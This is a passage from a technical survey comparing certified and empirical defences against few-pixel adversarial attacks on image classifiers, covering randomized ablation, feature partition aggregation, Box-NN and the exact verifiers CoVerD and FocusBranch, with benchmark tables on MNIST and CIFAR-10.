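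A sharper test uses an artificial base classifier that behaves as badly as the proof allows. For MNIST, where each copy shows k = 45 pixels, the classifier answers "1" if a copy shows any of twelve chosen pixels in an altered colour, and "7" otherwise. After 11 of those pixels change, "7" should still win with 52.0% of the votes. After all 12 change, it should lose with 48.9%. If the copies show 75 pixels by mistake, "7" already loses after 11 changes, with only 33%.

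### The Pointwise attack on MNIST

Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier with k = 45 using the Pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues, which needs only the classifier's answers. It adds random black and white pixels until the label is wrong. Then it restores the original pixels one at a time, undoing any restoration that brings the right label back, until it can restore no more. Levine and Feizi ran it from ten random starts per image and kept the smallest successful change. They took the figures for the other classifiers from Schott and colleagues:

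| Classifier | Accuracy | Median successful attack (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 9 |
| The same kind of network on black-and-white digits | 98.5% | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 |
| Network trained against L∞ attacks | 98.8% | 4 |
| Schott and colleagues' defence | 99.0% | 16.5 |
| Schott and colleagues' defence on black-and-white digits | 99.0% | 22 |
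| Randomized ablation, k = 45 | 96.7% | 31 |

Each query to the smoothed classifier took 10,000 runs of the base classifier, so Levine and Feizi attacked only 275 digits. They counted an abstention as a successful attack, even if the correct label was still slightly ahead. Their altered digits therefore lie on the boundary between two labels, and forcing a definite wrong answer could require changing more pixels.

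Together with the median certified radius of 8, the attack puts the median breaking point between 9 and roughly 31 pixels. The proof by Jia and colleagues settles whether the certificate is tight. Levine and Feizi take the closeness of their certified 8 pixels to the 9 that defeat an ordinary network as a sign of tightness, but the two numbers belong to different classifiers, so comparing them doesn't show whether the certificate is tight.

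If a digit's correct label has 90% of the votes, 9 changed pixels could overturn it in the worst case, because 41% of the copies show at least one of those pixels and might all switch. With 31 changed pixels, 85% of the copies show at least one, yet the label only just loses, so roughly half of the affected copies must still get the right label.

One explanation is that the base classifier relies on whole strokes and tolerates some wrong pixels. Another is that the attack chose less effective pixels. The Pointwise attack ends when no single pixel can return to its original colour without making the attack fail, but a much smaller change might work at positions that its random start never touched. The votes are also noisy, so the attack can easily misidentify which pixels matter. If 31 pixels remove about 40 percentage points of the vote, the average pixel removes 1.3 points, while a share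 near one half estimated from 10,000 copies has a standard error of 0.5 points.

Levine and Feizi note that the Pointwise attack does about as well on an ordinary network as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, with a median of 9 pixels against a mean of 8.5. This doesn't show that Pointwise does as well on a smoothed classifier. Carlini and Wagner's attack follows gradients, which show how the output changes with a small change in each pixel, and votes have no useful gradient. An attacker who knows the network could instead use the class scores behind the votes and average their gradients over many ablated copies of the image. Researchers had already attacked Gaussian smoothing in a similar way. Levine and Feizi did not adapt that approach, because the result would have differed too much from the standard attack to compare with other defences.

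### Robustness without a proof

Adversarial training produces ordinary networks that resist known attacks. At each training step, a program alters the current images to fool the network, and the network learns from the altered versions. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tested such networks on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may change 20 pixels. They used Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, some with access to the network's internals and some without.

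| Training method | One attack step per image | Twenty attack steps per image |
|---|---|---|
| sAT, which trains on the attacked images | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES, which also rewards consistent answers on clean and attacked images | 31.0% | 61.7% |

The percentages show how many test images the network still labelled correctly. The network that scored 0.0% labelled 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack it had trained on. Testing it only with that weak attack would have made it look extremely robust. Zhong and colleagues trace the failure to the positions of the changed pixels. The one-step attack chooses poor positions, so the network learns to resist changes there and stays defenceless elsewhere.

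The 61.7% is an upper limit on that network's accuracy under 20-pixel attacks, because a stronger attack could lower it. Certified figures are lower limits, and Jia and colleagues' certificate guarantees that randomized ablation labels at least 37.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, however an attacker changes 24 pixels. It is therefore unclear which classifier would do better against the best possible attacker.

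### A separate network for each group of pixels

Several other methods prove L0 guarantees without sampling error. One, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call feature partition aggregation, takes a vote among networks trained on separate groups of pixels. It counts every vote instead of estimating vote shares, so its radius, half the winner's lead under a simple vote, is certain.

The run-off gives larger radii than a simple vote. Suppose 40 of 115 networks vote "cat", 30 vote "dog", 20 vote "frog" and the rest spread their votes thinly. "Cat" leads by 10 and wins ties, so a simple vote certifies 5 pixels. In the run-off, every network chooses between "cat" and "dog" by comparing the scores it gives them. If 30 of the 45 networks that voted for neither prefer "cat", then "cat" wins 70 to 45, and an attacker must alter 13 votes to reverse that result.

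The attacker could also try to eliminate "cat" in the first round by raising both "dog" and "frog" above it. Moving ten votes from "cat" to "frog" only produces a three-way tie at 30, so the attacker needs to alter 11 votes. The run-off therefore certifies 10 pixels, provided that no other label comes close to "cat" in a direct contest.

The best median radii are 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, but they come with lower accuracy than ablation has at its best median, which is 10. Comparing the methods at the same median is more informative. At a median of 10 pixels, 40 networks label 75.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 64.7% for ablation, and 25 networks label 96.1% of MNIST images correctly, compared with 93.1%.

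Ablation has a higher maximum certificate than a vote among 115 networks, each given about 9 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The vote certifies at most 57 pixels, when it is unanimous, while ablation with k = 9 could certify up to 75. In practice, few images get near either limit. With 115 networks and a simple vote, certified accuracy is 51.2% at 10 pixels, 29.1% at 30 and 8.9% at 50.

#### Why the ablation baseline improved

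Hammoudeh and Lowd's median for ablation is 10 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, up from the 7 and 8 that Levine and Feizi reported. The increase came from retaining fewer pixels and bounding every label's share separately. Better networks don't explain it, because the original certificate again gave best medians of 7 and 8 when Hammoudeh and Lowd reran it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd credit Jia and colleagues' tight analysis for the stronger baseline's medians, but Levine and Feizi's own gap condition would have given practically the same ones. The stronger baseline is the right one for judging newer methods, and it reduces feature partition aggregation's lead from 6 pixels to 3 on CIFAR-10 and from 4 to 2 on MNIST.

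#### The claimed speed-up

The claim that feature partition aggregation is up to 3,000 times faster than randomized ablation comes from weather records, on which it used 21 sets of decision trees. On images, it was 743 times faster for CIFAR-10 and 235 times faster for MNIST, where certifying a digit took 2.9 milliseconds instead of 0.68 seconds. These comparisons used 100,000 ablated copies per image. With Levine and Feizi's 11,000 copies, ablation would take about a ninth as long, and the CIFAR-10 speedup would fall to about 80 times.

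The method also needs some care in assigning pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd give each network every T-th pixel, where T is the number of networks. If T equals the image width, each network gets a single column and does badly. They left such values of T out of their detailed results. They also did not test the method on ImageNet, where training a separate network for each group of pixels would take a lot of computation.

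### Distance to labelled boxes

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* uses a nearest-neighbour classifier called Box-NN, which gives an image the label of the nearest stored example, without using networks or votes. Each example is a box, which consists of a label and a permitted range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges.

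Changing one pixel can raise or lower each of these distances by at most 1. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. After ρ changes, the first box is at most d₁ + ρ away, and every box with a different label is at least d₂ − ρ away. The label cannot change as long as

ρ < (d₂ − d₁)/2.

If d₁ is 40 and d₂ is 67, for example, the certified radius is 13 pixels.

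Training starts with boxes around randomly chosen training images. Each box gives every pixel a range that extends 0.1 on either side of its value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient descent then moves the edges of the boxes to enlarge the average certificate. The number of pixels outside their ranges has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with the total amount by which pixels fall outside their ranges. The final certificate uses the exact count.

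| Dataset | Box-NN | Ablation, original certificate | Ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | Feature partition, simple vote | Feature partition, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| FashionMNIST | 22 | 16 | – | – | – |

The numbers are median certified radii in pixels. FashionMNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. On both datasets, Box-NN has lower certified accuracy than some ablation classifiers at small radii but higher accuracy than them at most of the larger radii, so it is a worse choice if an attacker can change only a few pixels. The FashionMNIST comparison uses only the weaker ablation certificate, and Box-NN's 6-pixel lead might shrink with the stronger one, as it does on MNIST.

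The paper motivates the boxes with a theorem about where images lie. If a classifier's error is at most δ when an attacker can change up to ε pixels, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its images in a region of volume at most C × exp(−ε²/n). Here n is the number of pixels, the space of all possible images has volume 1, and C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the classifier. For 13 pixels of an MNIST digit, the exponential is 0.81, so the theorem barely restricts where the digits lie. The evidence for Box-NN is its measured radii, which cover only small greyscale images. Learning good boxes becomes harder on more complicated datasets.

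### Exact proofs for ordinary networks

An exact verifier determines whether changing up to t pixels of a given image can alter the label an ordinary trained network assigns to it. Calzone was the first such program for few-pixel attacks. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone works and presents a faster successor, CoVerD.

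Both programs use GPUPoly, an existing verifier that lets a chosen set of pixels take any values, keeps the others fixed and bounds the network's scores layer by layer. If GPUPoly proves that no values of 34 chosen pixels can change the label, the proof also covers all 46,376 ways to pick 4 of those pixels. The verifier therefore needs a covering design, which is a collection of larger sets such that every possible set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them.

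For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but seven triples contain all of them: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. Proving robustness for the seven triples proves it for any two changed pixels.

GPUPoly's bounds are approximate, so it can fail to prove a set safe even when it is. The verifier then covers that set with smaller sets and tries again. If GPUPoly still fails on a set of t pixels, a slower exact solver either proves the set safe or finds a successful attack.

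Calzone's coverings were far from the smallest possible, and Calzone often exceeded a five-hour limit when checking 5 changed pixels. Finite geometry provides much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, which do not include 784, the number of pixels. CoVerD takes a geometry with more points, matches 784 of them to the pixels and deletes the others from every set. The resulting sets differ in size, but every combination of t pixels is still contained in at least one of them.

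For one MNIST digit and 4 changed pixels, CoVerD could use either 292,561 sets of about 34 pixels or 137,561 sets of about 41. In trial runs, GPUPoly succeeded on 94% of the 34-pixel sets but only 66% of the 41-pixel sets. CoVerD selected the 34-pixel sets because it would have to split fewer of them. The proof took 659,326 GPUPoly runs and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. Checking every set of four pixels separately would have taken 1.6 × 10¹⁰ checks.

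Shapira and colleagues found that CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for 4 changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for 5. It completed some proofs for 6 pixels within 42 minutes. In its hardest tests, with 5 or 6 changed pixels and a five-hour limit, it reached an answer in 73% of cases.

CoVerD still does unnecessary work because GPUPoly allows all 34 pixels in a set to change at once, although the attacker may change only 4. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) replaces GPUPoly's bound with one that adds up only the t most damaging changes. The new bound alone is typically too loose when the attacker may choose from all pixels of an image. On the smaller sets that CoVerD examines, it succeeds at least as often as the original, and often more.

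FocusBranch, the program by Deng and colleagues, can also examine cases in which only some of the changed pixels lie in a given set. For 5 changed pixels, one case might be pixel 300 changing with any four others. A single successful bound covers more than 15 billion sets of five. If the bound fails, FocusBranch fixes a second changed pixel and examines the resulting pairs. It can also start from a covering, as CoVerD does, and it uses trial runs on each image to predict which approach will be faster.

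Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons. They first removed images that the network got wrong or that a known attack could defeat within the pixel budget. The table counts the remaining cases over all networks, so the same image can appear more than once:

| Changed pixels | Cases | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
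| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

With 5 changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image, CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases, CoVerD with the 2025 bound proved 375, and FocusBranch proved 641. The short limit puts CoVerD at a disadvantage, since its own tests allowed up to five hours. FocusBranch's successful proofs averaged 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, using a server with four graphics processors.

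The largest network and the only CIFAR-10 network were much harder to verify. Deng and colleagues tested each on ten images with 3 changed pixels. They proved 8 of 9 cases for the large network, in an average of 793 seconds, and 4 of 5 for the CIFAR-10 network, in an average of 302 seconds. Large photographs would add to the difficulty, because an ImageNet image has about 2 × 10¹³ sets of 3 pixels, which is more than the number of sets of 5 pixels in an MNIST digit.

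These verifiers can't close the gap between 8 and 31 pixels for the smoothed digits either. The ideal vote combines about 4 × 10⁷³ runs of the base classifier, and an exact verifier would have to analyse them together.

### Guarantees and costs side by side

| Method | Guarantee | Classifiers it applies to | Largest images tested | Work to certify one image | Work to label one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
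| Randomized ablation | Holds except with probability α | A network trained on ablated copies | ImageNet | 11,000 to 100,000 network runs; 5.4 s on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 | Typically 100 to 10,000 network runs |
| Feature partition aggregation | Certain | Many small networks with separate pixels | CIFAR-10 | One run of each network; 7 ms for 115 networks | The same |
| Box-NN | Certain | Labelled boxes | MNIST and FashionMNIST | One distance per box | The same |
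| CoVerD | Certain if it finishes | Ordinary small networks | CIFAR-10 | Up to hours on eight graphics processors | One network run |
| FocusBranch | Certain if it finishes | Ordinary networks with up to 34,688 neurons | CIFAR-10 | Under a second to an hour on a server with four graphics processors | One network run |
| Adversarial training | None | Ordinary networks | CIFAR-10 | No certificate | One network run |

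These methods do some of their computation at different times. An ordinary network labels each new image in one run, and an exact verifier runs only when someone wants a proof for a particular image. Ablation needs many runs for every label, even when no one wants a certificate. Feature partition aggregation needs little computation for labeling or certifying but requires more training.

The times in seconds come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. FocusBranch's averages leave out the cases it failed to prove. On one fully connected network with 6 changed pixels, it proved 13 of 59 cases at an average of 401 seconds. If the other 46 ran to the 30-minute limit, the average over all 59 cases was about 1,490 seconds.

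FocusBranch's 98.8% success rate for 4 changed pixels isn't directly comparable with certified accuracy, because it excludes misclassified images and those with known attacks, while certified accuracy counts every test image. When every image is counted, Deng and colleagues' best network for 4 pixels has proofs for 87 of 100 MNIST digits. Ablation with k = 60, using Jia and colleagues' certificate, reaches 88.5% of 10,000 digits. The first figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the two results are indistinguishable. However, the first counts exact proofs for an ordinary network, while the second counts probabilistic guarantees for a smoothed classifier.
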